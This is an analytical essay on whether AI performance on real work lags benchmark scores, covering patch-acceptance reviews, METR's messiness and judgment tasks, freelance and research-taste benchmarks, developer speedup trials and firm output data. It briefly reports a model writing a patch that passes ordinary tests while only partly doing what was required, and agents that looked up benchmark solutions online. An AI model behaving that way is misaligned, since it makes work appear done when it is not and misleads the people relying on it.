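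One task requires a single function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 tended to use the new function for the first line of a long warning and print the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical today, so the code would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changed where warnings go, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made it essential that the function print every line, so the solution failed.

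When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the highest scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Progress since then has been faster than a persistent gap would suggest. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports about 30% on the hardest tasks for Claude Fable 5, compared with around 10% for an earlier Opus model. Measured from Opus 4.8's 13.4%, the odds of success nearly tripled. On SWE-bench Pro, which relies on tests alone, the odds rose by a factor of 1.8 between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

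This is weak evidence against the slower-slope model, because Cognition sells coding agents, Anthropic sells the model, and the scores are weighted totals instead of simple success rates. The scoring has also changed since June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives zero to runs that unfairly looked up solutions online, and Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

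A more direct test would be to repeat the maintainer review with a model from autumn 2026, ideally letting the agent revise its patches after feedback. If acceptance lags test scores by a constant one year, adjusted acceptance should be about 66%, Sonnet 4.5's test score. Extending the slower trend that METR fitted to acceptance gives about 61%, and the flat line preferred by Entropic Thoughts gives about a third. With 95 issues, the standard error would be around 7 points. That could rule out stagnation, but separating 66% from 61% would take nearly 900 issues, more than SWE-bench Verified contains.

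## Progress on open-ended work compared with checkable work

The maintainers in METR's study reviewed fixes for bugs that someone had already described. Much software and research work starts earlier, before anyone has decided what the problem is or what a good result would look like. If AI systems improve at this work as fast as they do on automatically graded tests, that would be evidence against a slower slope or a ceiling, but it wouldn't distinguish a constant lag from a fixed ratio.

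Work can be open-ended because it is hard to specify or because it is hard to score. A client can write a precise brief for a logo, but only a person can judge the result. "Make our website faster" is vague, but a program can time the pages. Choosing a research question to spend a year on is hard both to specify and to score, and there is much less evidence about such work.

### METR's messiness factors

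METR first tried to compare the two rates of progress in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its original time-horizon paper. METR scored each task by counting how many of 16 messiness factors applied to it.

Five of the factors correspond to the differences from real work that Witkin cites, such as limited resources and irreversible mistakes. Three concern the setting: the task comes from real life, the agent can't easily start over, or an opponent exploits weak play. Four concern the goal and the feedback: the instructions don't explain the scoring, the agent has no ready-made way to check its work, the solution has to work in cases nobody mentioned, or it is hard to tell what would have happened otherwise. The last four apply when the agent must look for information, handle a novel situation, modify itself, or improve its own abilities.

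METR's tasks were fairly tidy by this standard. None scored above 8, and METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length would predict. With the β of 0.56 implied by GPT-5's figures, a drop from 50% to 42% is like cutting the time horizon by a third. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AI systems recover that loss in about two months, so performance on a task four points messier would lag by roughly eight months. This conversion is rough, but it shows that messiness can produce a sizable gap even if progress on messy tasks is just as fast.

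METR found similar trends on the messier and tidier halves of its tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This was decent early evidence for parallel progress, but the trend on the messier half depends mostly on a few recent models. Messy tasks tended to be long, with very few that were both short and messy, and older models failed nearly all the long tasks.

Another problem is that METR's list favored features that seemed to trouble the models of the time. METR warned that adjustments based on the list might work less well for models released much earlier or later. A later model could overcome the difficulties on the list and seem to be catching up on messy work in general, while still struggling with difficulties that nobody had noticed in 2025.

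### METR's hard-to-score tasks

METR's November 2026 update added tasks that depend on judgment. Kinniment and colleagues put the longest time horizons on checkable tasks at 27 hours, and found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization. Models were also improving on the hard-to-score tasks, but from a lower level.

In one of these tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is a reasonable test of research judgment because a design can look competent on paper and still fail to measure something that matters, be easy to game, or cost more to run than METR can afford.

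Press accounts make the result sound worse than METR's own ratings do. Newsroom America, summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, led with the finding that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Later in the article, it reported that METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

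Both statements can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness. For example, METR might judge a design sound but not worth building. The ratings are more informative about progress because they compare two generations of models. A count of useful designs would be zero both for a model that misunderstood the task and for one that narrowly missed.

The ratings are evidence against a complete standstill in this kind of judgment, but they do not measure the rate of progress. Nobody can say whether the step from clearly below to borderline above is equivalent to one doubling of a time horizon or five. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

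In the update, models also scored philosophical arguments, but less well than people did. METR (2026) seems to have used the same kind of task two months earlier, when it tested Opus 5.5 before the model's September release. It had 10 business days of access and used five tasks. One was a budget version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, which a program can time. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, used a dataset of arguments that already had ratings.

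Once people have rated the arguments, a program can grade any model's judgment by comparing its ratings with theirs. AI companies could also train models on such ratings, which would probably raise the models' scores. It would then be unclear whether the models had become better at judging arguments or only at predicting these particular raters.

Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI's effects to be slow, welcomed METR's move to more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. A shortfall today is equally consistent with his view and with a constant lag.

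### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how fast AI agents are improving at work that people have to judge. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video, product design and game development. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare this work with what the freelancer delivered. The agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

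In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The odds of success rose about 27-fold in those 13 months. METR's curve with a β of 0.56 implies that the odds on a fixed set of tasks would rise seven- to eightfold over the same period if the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months. The slower-slope model predicts slower growth on work that a program can't grade, but growth here was apparently faster. The multiple is uncertain because the starting score of 2.5% represents only six of 240 projects. But if the true figure had been twelve, the odds would still have risen about 13-fold. Even the models at 21% had about ten times the odds of the best agent a year earlier.

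This is strong evidence against a low ceiling and moderate evidence against a slower slope. The comparison with METR's curve holds only if success falls with task length for freelance projects as it does for software, which nobody has shown. If β were about 0.9 for these projects, the same growth in horizons would explain the whole rise.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from better judgment. Many of the failures in 2025 were basic, such as corrupted files and unfinished videos. An agent can avoid these by opening its files and comparing them with the brief, so much of the gain may have come from the easily checked part of the work.

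The projects are hard to score, but they are better specified than most jobs. The client has already decided what to buy and written it down, and the agent doesn't have to negotiate the requirements or maintain the result long term. A software team deciding whether to split up its payment system works from much vaguer instructions.

### Choosing experiments

Research judgment is more relevant to automated AI research than freelance design is. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well a model chooses experiments and interprets their results when it is given a problem, which is one part of research judgment.

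TasteVal separates this from coding ability by using two agents. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. The Researcher then chooses the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of computing time or 120 hours have passed. The eight tasks cover topics that include choosing training data and making models resistant to attack.

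The comparison with people is fairly demanding. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours first. The experts had the same Coder and computing budget, but no AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted.

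The main result is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2x. Opus 5.5 reached 2.3x, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average cost per run was $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. For frontier models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since.

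The speed-up depends on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, ignoring how much computing each run used. On that measure, frontier models doubled their performance relative to the experts every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

The measures can differ this much because scores improve slowly late in a run. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that scored 11% higher than the expert throughout would reach 1.0 after 20 hours, so an 11% better score would count as a 2x compute multiplier. The multiplier is probably the more useful measure for a company short of computing power. But a multiplier that doubles every 3 months doesn't mean that research judgment in general is doubling at that pace.

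TasteVal's tasks are also designed so that success can be checked. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little random noise, and the Researcher sees a score after each submission. Jaffe and Sherburn rated their tasks at 7.5 on METR's messiness scale, about twice the average of METR's original tasks, but they concede that the messiness features their tasks still lack are among the most important for frontier research. The work at which Opus 5.5 beat the experts thus takes judgment but gives quick, clear feedback.

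### Hiding the score

Jaffe and Sherburn partly tested whether the feedback mattered. For four tasks they took away the scoring function and the data used for practice scores. They told the Researcher that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and the newer Opus 5.0, attempted both versions:

| Compute multiplier | Opus 4.5 | Opus 5.0 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
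| Score visible | 0.14x | 1.12x | 8x |
| Score hidden | 0.057x | 0.54x | 9.5x |

Hiding the score cut both multipliers by roughly half, but the proportional improvement from one model to the other stayed about the same, as a fixed ratio predicts. At a doubling time of 3 months, losing half the multiplier puts a model about three months behind, far less than the 15 to 23 months implied by Naam's ratios. The lag may be even smaller, because the experts could see their scores throughout and might also have done worse without them.

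The evidence for equal growth is thin, however, because with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. If each doubling with a visible score corresponded to only 0.8 of a doubling with a hidden score, the bottom row would show growth of 5.3x instead of 9.5x, and four tasks are probably too few to detect that difference.

The models' methods are more encouraging than the numbers alone. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly tested itself on training data it had set aside, and the resulting scores often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets resembling what it thought the hidden score would cover. The newer model was therefore better at turning a vague goal into something it could check, which is one way progress on checkable work could carry over to open-ended work.

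The vague instructions were still based on a definite number, and Jaffe and Sherburn took care not to obscure it so much that success depended on luck. A researcher deciding whether a new training method is promising may have no such number to guess.

### Where models still fall short of experts

The overall multiplier does not show some weaknesses in the models' methods. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much results varied when nothing important had changed, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to combine several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. On TasteVal, a hidden test set limits the reward for treating noise as improvement. In ordinary research, the same mistake could lead a team to spend months building on a false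 result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked for new ideas by having Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 final submissions by how much they differed from published methods. None contained an invented component, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs.

The experts didn't invent anything either, so this result doesn't necessarily show a limit on what models can do. About 20% of the experts' submissions tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published methods, and 8% changed one of the methods they borrowed. The tasks may simply not reward invention within 40 hours of computing. Models had rarely changed a borrowed method before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so there has been some progress. Jaffe and Sherburn think progress could slow once tuning and combining known methods no longer bring further gains, but the result doesn't settle that question.

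Models have improved more gradually at predicting the results of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave them descriptions of 1,173 experiments and asked what score each would get. The latest models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of that gap by about October 2030. Progress has been fairly slow even though a program can check these predictions exactly, so how fast models acquire a skill evidently depends on more than whether a program can grade it.

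### Choosing what to work on

TasteVal gives the model a problem, so it doesn't test whether the model can find one worth solving. Other 2026 studies have tested parts of that skill, and models did worse than people in those that compared the two.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The correct answers came from experienced researchers, who discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores. The benchmark keeps only judgments the researchers were strongly confident in, which leaves 92 pairs. Human researchers would agree with the answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With a sample this small, the 95% interval for Fable 5 runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model is almost certainly worse than human researchers at this task and barely distinguishable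 from guessing.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) had LLM agents read a collection of papers and propose research based on it, then judged the proposals against the 2026 papers in which researchers cited the same collection. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short of the human research community. They were better at finding the directions researchers pursued than at coming up with the specific approaches those researchers used.

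This standard counts an excellent idea as a miss if nobody happened to try it in 2026, and it gives agents credit for following fashion. *IdeaTaste* is therefore better evidence that agents choose differently from people than that they choose worse. Researchers' preferences in *TASTE* have a similar limitation, since even experienced people can misjudge which project will work out. TasteVal avoids this by running the experiments, but that requires problems whose results can be scored.

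*rTaste* (2026) asked models to propose small experiments inspired by a recent paper. Most of the experiments were sound, but most either tested the paper itself or extended it in ways many researchers would have thought of, and few opened a new direction. This work is useful because it lets people check a new paper's claims for a few dollars each. The study had no human comparison, so it can't show whether researchers with the same small budgets would have been more original.

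The main weakness of these results for choosing between a lag and a gap is that they measure the level of performance, not its growth. Fable 5's 60% on *TASTE* might be up from 50% a year earlier, or scores might have been about the same for several model generations. METR's ratings of evaluation designs are the closest thing to a trend on this kind of judgment, and they consist of two verbal grades a year apart.

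Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that if the parts of research judgment they left out are improving more slowly, their growth rate is an upper bound for research judgment as a whole. Naam found a growing difference between benchmark-based horizons and those measured inside OpenAI and Google, which would fit that possibility. A model that runs experiments twice as efficiently halves the computing a company needs to investigate a good question, but the computing saved can still be wasted on a bad one.

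## Measured speedups of developers and output of firms

An AI system can write good code and still save a developer little time, because the developer has to explain the task, wait for the code and check it. To measure the time saved, researchers have to compare similar work with and without AI. METR has run two such trials, and economists have followed hundreds of firms as they adopted coding tools. Developers seem to be getting faster with newer models, but firms finish only slightly more software even when they write much more code.

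### METR's early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial. METR recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour to work on their own open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real issues to fix and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

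Several earlier field studies counted lines of code or pull requests and found increases of 14% to 51%. Those counts can rise without anyone getting more done, for example if AI writes wordier code or developers split their work into smaller pieces. Fixing the list of tasks before randomization avoids this problem.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast when it made them about 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. This is a good reason to be wary of self-reported speedups, including those from staff of AI companies.

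The slowdown probably doesn't apply to programmers in general. These developers knew their code extremely well, so an AI tool had less to add. Only 44% had used Cursor before, so some of the lost time may have gone into learning it. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They could not completely rule out an artifact of the experiment, but the slowdown appeared in many different analyses of the data.

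### The follow-up trial and its missing tasks

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. The last column of this table converts the change in time into a change in speed:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
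| 16 developers, February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| 10 returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither group's result alone establishes a speedup. The evidence for an improvement between trials is somewhat stronger. Dividing 1.22 by 0.84 gives an improvement of 1.45x, and if the two estimates are independent, its interval runs from about 1.05x to 2x. But six of the original developers didn't return, and they may have been the ones who relied on AI most.

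METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because the cases in which AI helps most are missing. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Both kinds of selection make the measured speedup too small. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the selection worse by giving developers less reason to work without AI.

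Some developers also abandoned tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the tasks that were going slowly, the recorded times for work without AI are too short, which again makes AI look less helpful than it is.

Running several agents at once makes developers' time records less reliable. A developer might start an agent on one issue and work on something else until it finishes. Counting the whole wait as time spent on the first issue makes AI look slower than it was, while subtracting too much makes it look faster. Differences in quality could also bias the estimate in either direction, because some developers reported that the quality of their code, or the amount of tests and documentation, differed for the same task depending on whether they used AI.

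Developers said that agents had changed which tasks they attempted. Tasks that suit an agent may be worth less than the ones they replaced, in which case the hours saved on them overstate the benefit of AI.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the measured one, and its interviews with participants also suggest this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the acceleration from recent models as material. That seems likely, but the trial is very weak evidence of how large the acceleration is.

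### How much the speedup varies

A pseudonymous blogger's reanalysis gives some idea of how the missing tasks could affect the average. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) found that AI cut task time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The estimated cut for the developer who benefited most was 25%.

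These differences are only suggestive. TFD gave no margins of error and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger contrast. Still, if developers can tell in advance which tasks AI will speed up, withholding those tasks lowers the average, as METR feared.

TFD also tried a rough correction that assumed half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favorable ones in the data. This raised the estimated time saved to about 20%. But the correction can't account for tasks unlike any in the data, such as those that would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If such tasks made up a fifth of a developer's work, measured by how long it would take unaided, and AI saved 6% on the rest, the developer would be about 1.3 times as fast overall, and most of the time saved would come from the missing tasks. If they made up half the work, the developer would be about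 1.9 times as fast.

### Time savings in agent transcripts

Transcripts of coding agents avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, because nobody has to. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. For each person and day it calculated

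time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

For the numerator, a language model read a condensed transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. For the denominator, METR counted the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted only once even if several agents were running, so parallel work raised the factor.

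The seven factors ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The person with the highest factor ran 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5. Running more agents at once may be a better way of working, or that person may have used the extra agents for less important jobs.

Most of the errors make these factors too high. The model's time estimates were usually longer than human ones, though typically within a factor of two to three, and METR had only 34 human estimates for comparison. Staff also tend to do jobs they specialize in, which they would finish faster than the imagined engineer. When several staff members estimated their own time savings for a few days, every estimate was below the calculated factor.

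Another reason is that people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. METR found that about three and a half of one staff member's eight pull requests would not have existed without AI. Those made up 47% of the time that person's work was estimated to take without AI. If they were worth nothing, a factor of 4x would fall to about 2.1x. They were presumably worth something, so the true factor lies between 2.1x and 4x. Epoch AI makes the same point about estimates for engineers working on OpenAI's Codex, who would have built less, or built it differently, without AI.

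Even a correct speedup factor would apply only to work done with the coding agent, so the speedup across a whole job is lower. AI help outside the agent could raise the total, but METR doubts this mattered much for its staff.

METR calls the factors a soft upper bound on uplift. The late-2025 trial probably underestimates uplift and the transcripts probably overestimate it, so the range for early 2026 is wide. The two studies also didn't cover the same people. Both are consistent with rising uplift, but constant-lag, fixed-ratio and slower-slope models all predict that, so only a ceiling at or near zero looks implausible.

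### Chen and Stratton on firms

A company benefits from faster coding only if it ships more or better software, or needs fewer people to make it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking what engineering teams do. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. It combines GitHub activity with data from calendars and from Jira, where teams record tasks and mark them as resolved.

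The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet. If resolved issues rose by 10% in the first group and 6% in the second over the same period, the estimated effect would be about 4%. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have had similar trends without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because the timing of adoption often depends on how long security and legal approval takes.

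There is also a newer version, dated November 14, with data up to August 2026 on 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports its main results, which appear in the last column:

| Outcome | AI assistants, data to March 2026 | Coding agents, data to March 2026 | Coding agents, data to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (not significant) | +30% | +44% |
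| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | Small, not significant | Small, not significant; more than 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significant |

Pass-through is the share of a gain in coding that appears as more finished software. In the newer data it is 38% when the coding gain is measured in pull requests and 31% when it is measured in lines of code. In the older data it is at most 52% and 40%, respectively. So finished output seems to have grown between the two versions, but there is no sign that pass-through improved. The set of firms also changed, so the two versions are only loosely comparable.

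To check whether teams had put more work into each issue, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each one, and found no change in the average. The study counts everyone at a firm that adopts a tool, including people who never open it, so the gain for an active user is probably larger. This limitation affects the size of the effects more than the ratio between them.

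Firms could also have benefited by making the same software with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in the number of engineers. Output per engineer could therefore have risen moderately without any increase in the count of resolved issues.

### The review bottleneck

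Chen and Stratton trace the weak pass-through to code review, in which another developer reads a change before the team accepts it. Suppose a team submits 10 pull requests a week and has time to review 11. A coding agent raises submissions by 23%, to 12.3. The team can merge only 11, which is 10% more than before, and the review queue grows by more than one every week. If each pull request also takes 20% longer to review because the code is worse, the team can review only about nine a week and merges fewer than it did without the agent.

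The firms in the study had more changes to review, a larger share of the changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. In the November data, according to Woodruff, the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which suggests that reviewers were catching the extra faults. But resolved bug reports are a poor measure of serious outages, and firms that pay for this kind of tracking may be more careful than most.

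More reviewers would help, but they are hard to find quickly. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. A new employee can start writing code with an agent in the first week but may need months to judge whether a change will break something elsewhere.

Chen and Stratton estimate that adopters nonetheless cut coding labor by 22.7% and increased review labor by 43.4%. Although 79.1% of the firms had AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing.

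How much review AI-written code needs depends partly on which agent wrote it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents in popular open-source projects. The odds that a project later reversed a change were half the baseline for the best agent and 31% above it for the worst. Agents' code needed no more follow-up work per line than human code. But people may have given the agents easy, well-specified jobs, and GitHub Copilot's pull requests already required several human reviews each.

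### More code than releases on GitHub

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the study of 100,000 GitHub developers that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, found even weaker pass-through. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and followed both for 30 weeks. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of the software that the developer publishes for others to use.

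| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Claude Code only | +981% | +199% | +146% | +29% |
| OpenAI Codex only | +793% | +94% | +62% | 0% |

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports headline figures of 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases. The 180% figure adds up commits from autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work unattended. The 30% figure leaves out unattended agents because they can't publish releases.

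The coding gains are much larger than those at Chen and Stratton's firms, mostly because the two studies measure different people. The GitHub sample includes many occasional programmers and averages each person's percentage change, so going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. Agents raised commits by 62% among the most active quarter of developers and by 217% among the least active. People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would inflate the measured gain. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at people who adopted Docker, a packaging tool with no AI in it, and found that their commits rose by 23%.

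The loss between code and releases is more robust than any single number in the table. It is smaller when measured from commits instead of lines of code, which agents write in great quantity, but it is still large. For both autocomplete and agents, each doubling of commits went with roughly 19% to 25% more releases, which resembles the slower-slope form of the persistent-gap model.

Demirer and colleagues explain the loss with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How well one can replace the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, they are useless except in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The estimate from the GitHub data is 0.25, which is close to that. If a share s of spending goes to a stage that AI then performs without limit and for free, output can rise at most by a factor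 of

(1 − s)^(−σ / (1 − σ))

When coding is half of the spending, the limit is only 1.26x at σ = 0.25.

This ceiling holds only if human effort at the later stage stays the same. If everyone who used to write code moved to reviewing and releasing it, effort there would double, and the limit would double to about 2.5x. Chen and Stratton found labor shifting in this direction.

Finished software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces studied, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people take longer than three months to discover good ones.

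### Are firms still adapting?

Weak pass-through is consistent with a persistent gap, but it could also be temporary if firms are still reorganizing. Quartz (2026) notes that the GitHub data can't show which explanation is right. Each generation of tools widened the gap between code and releases, as the persistent-gap model predicts. But under a constant lag, a new generation would also widen it until teams caught up.

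A better test is to follow a team as it gains experience with one tool. One company ordered its developers to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, and reached the target ten months later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) attributes the gain to each developer's accumulated use of AI, because developers who used it more gained more. This supports an adoption lag of most of a year. The evidence is weaker than a trial's, because developers chose how much to use AI and the tools presumably improved over those ten months.

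Demirer and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about learning. They followed people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks and found that its effect on their commits fell, leveled off and then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. People who adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model stayed the same for months, showed no such rise. Better models therefore seem to have mattered more than practice. The data cover only about a month after Opus 4.5's release, but such a quick response makes a long adoption lag in coding itself unlikely.

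Both findings could be right if developers take up a better model within weeks while companies take much longer to change the work around it. A developer can switch models in a menu, but reorganizing review means moving people, deciding which changes need a human reader and building tests that reviewers trust. In the MIT Sloan article, Demirer recommends smaller teams and more people on merging, releasing and maintaining software. A company would need months to find out whether such changes worked, and productivity may dip in the meantime, as McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found when American manufacturers adopted industrial AI.

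The company with the doubling target got around the review bottleneck by automating much of the reviewing. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated reviews soon covered more changes than human reviews did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates of reversals and later fixes stayed flat. This is evidence against human review setting a hard limit on output, but it comes from only one company, and some faults may not have surfaced yet. The company also measured success by merged pull requests, which don't measure how much more its customers received.

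Chen and Stratton's projections depend heavily on the pace of review. According to Woodruff, their model has software output rising 57.8% by 2031 and then leveling off if review stays at its current pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises 341.4%. Output reaches a ceiling in the first projection, while the second is close to what a constant lag would produce. Data through August 2026 don't yet favor the second. Output gains have grown along with coding gains, but the share of coding gains that gets through review has not clearly risen.

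For finished software, the slower-slope model currently fits better than a constant lag. This finding is about how firms turn code into products, and it doesn't show that AI models' coding ability falls further behind their scores. Chen and Stratton could test the constant-lag model with their existing records by grouping firms according to when they adopted agents. If the lag comes from reorganization, firms that adopted agents in mid-2025 should now have higher pass-through than firms that adopted them this spring.

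## Evidence from inside AI companies

Companies that build AI models can use them before anyone else, and their staff know better than most people what the models can do, so delays in adoption should matter least there. If there is still a wide gap between benchmark scores and usefulness inside these companies, either the models lack some abilities or the comparison is faulty. OpenAI's and Google's measurements of their own staff's tasks suggest that the gap is wide and may be growing. Anthropic's figures suggest that AI already makes its researchers several times as productive.

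### Task horizons at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, tracks how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, how they spend their time, and how much code and how many experiments they produce. Its most widely reported result, as given in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), is that agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

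*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex inference coding tasks, which involve the software that runs finished models. If both kinds of work take people equally long, this difference equals more than four doublings of the time horizon on METR's curve with a β of 0.56, or about 16 months of progress at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found. The result counts against the argument that models mainly struggle with work a program can't grade, because a program can usually check the output of inference code and measure its speed.

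Udinmwen also reports that researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, so cost does not seem to limit adoption much.

Google published its own figure in October with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam compares both companies' internal horizons at 80% success with benchmark-based estimates. The ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so a researcher who wants an agent to succeed 80% of the time could hand over only about ten minutes' work at a time.

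### Naam's ratios

Naam estimated each model's METR horizon from its ECI score. These benchmark horizons were six to seven hours, 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, these ratios correspond to delays of about 18 and 19 months.

Naam also gives much larger ratios, which are less useful here. An estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1 is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, but these ratios compare one model's benchmark scores with another model's work. The ratios of 111 and 114 for the original *AI 2027* scenario test a forecast from 2025, so they don't show how far usefulness trails actual scores.

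If the ratios of 33 and 41 are right, they are a problem for the constant-lag model in particular. A delay stays constant through a speed-up only if it comes mainly from people adapting, and OpenAI's researchers are unlikely to be 18 months behind in learning to use their own company's agents. A capability gap would be a better explanation, which would favor a fixed ratio or one of the stronger forms of the persistent-gap model.

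### Are the two sides alike?

The two horizons come from different tasks, different people and different ways of judging success. The table shows how much some of these differences could change OpenAI's ratio. Each row after the first changes one thing.

| Comparison | Ratio | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Naam's estimate, at 80% success | 33 | 18 months |
| METR's measured horizon instead of the ECI estimate | 24 | 17 months |
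| 50% success instead of 80% | 13 | 13 months |
| One delegated task in ten is impossible | 14 | 14 months |
| Newcomers need 5 to 18 times as long as OpenAI's staff | 2–7 | 3–10 months |

Converting from the ECI seems to be a minor problem. Kinniment and colleagues measured 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models. On METR's curve, the 80% horizon would be 5.6 times shorter, or just under five hours, not far below Naam's estimate.

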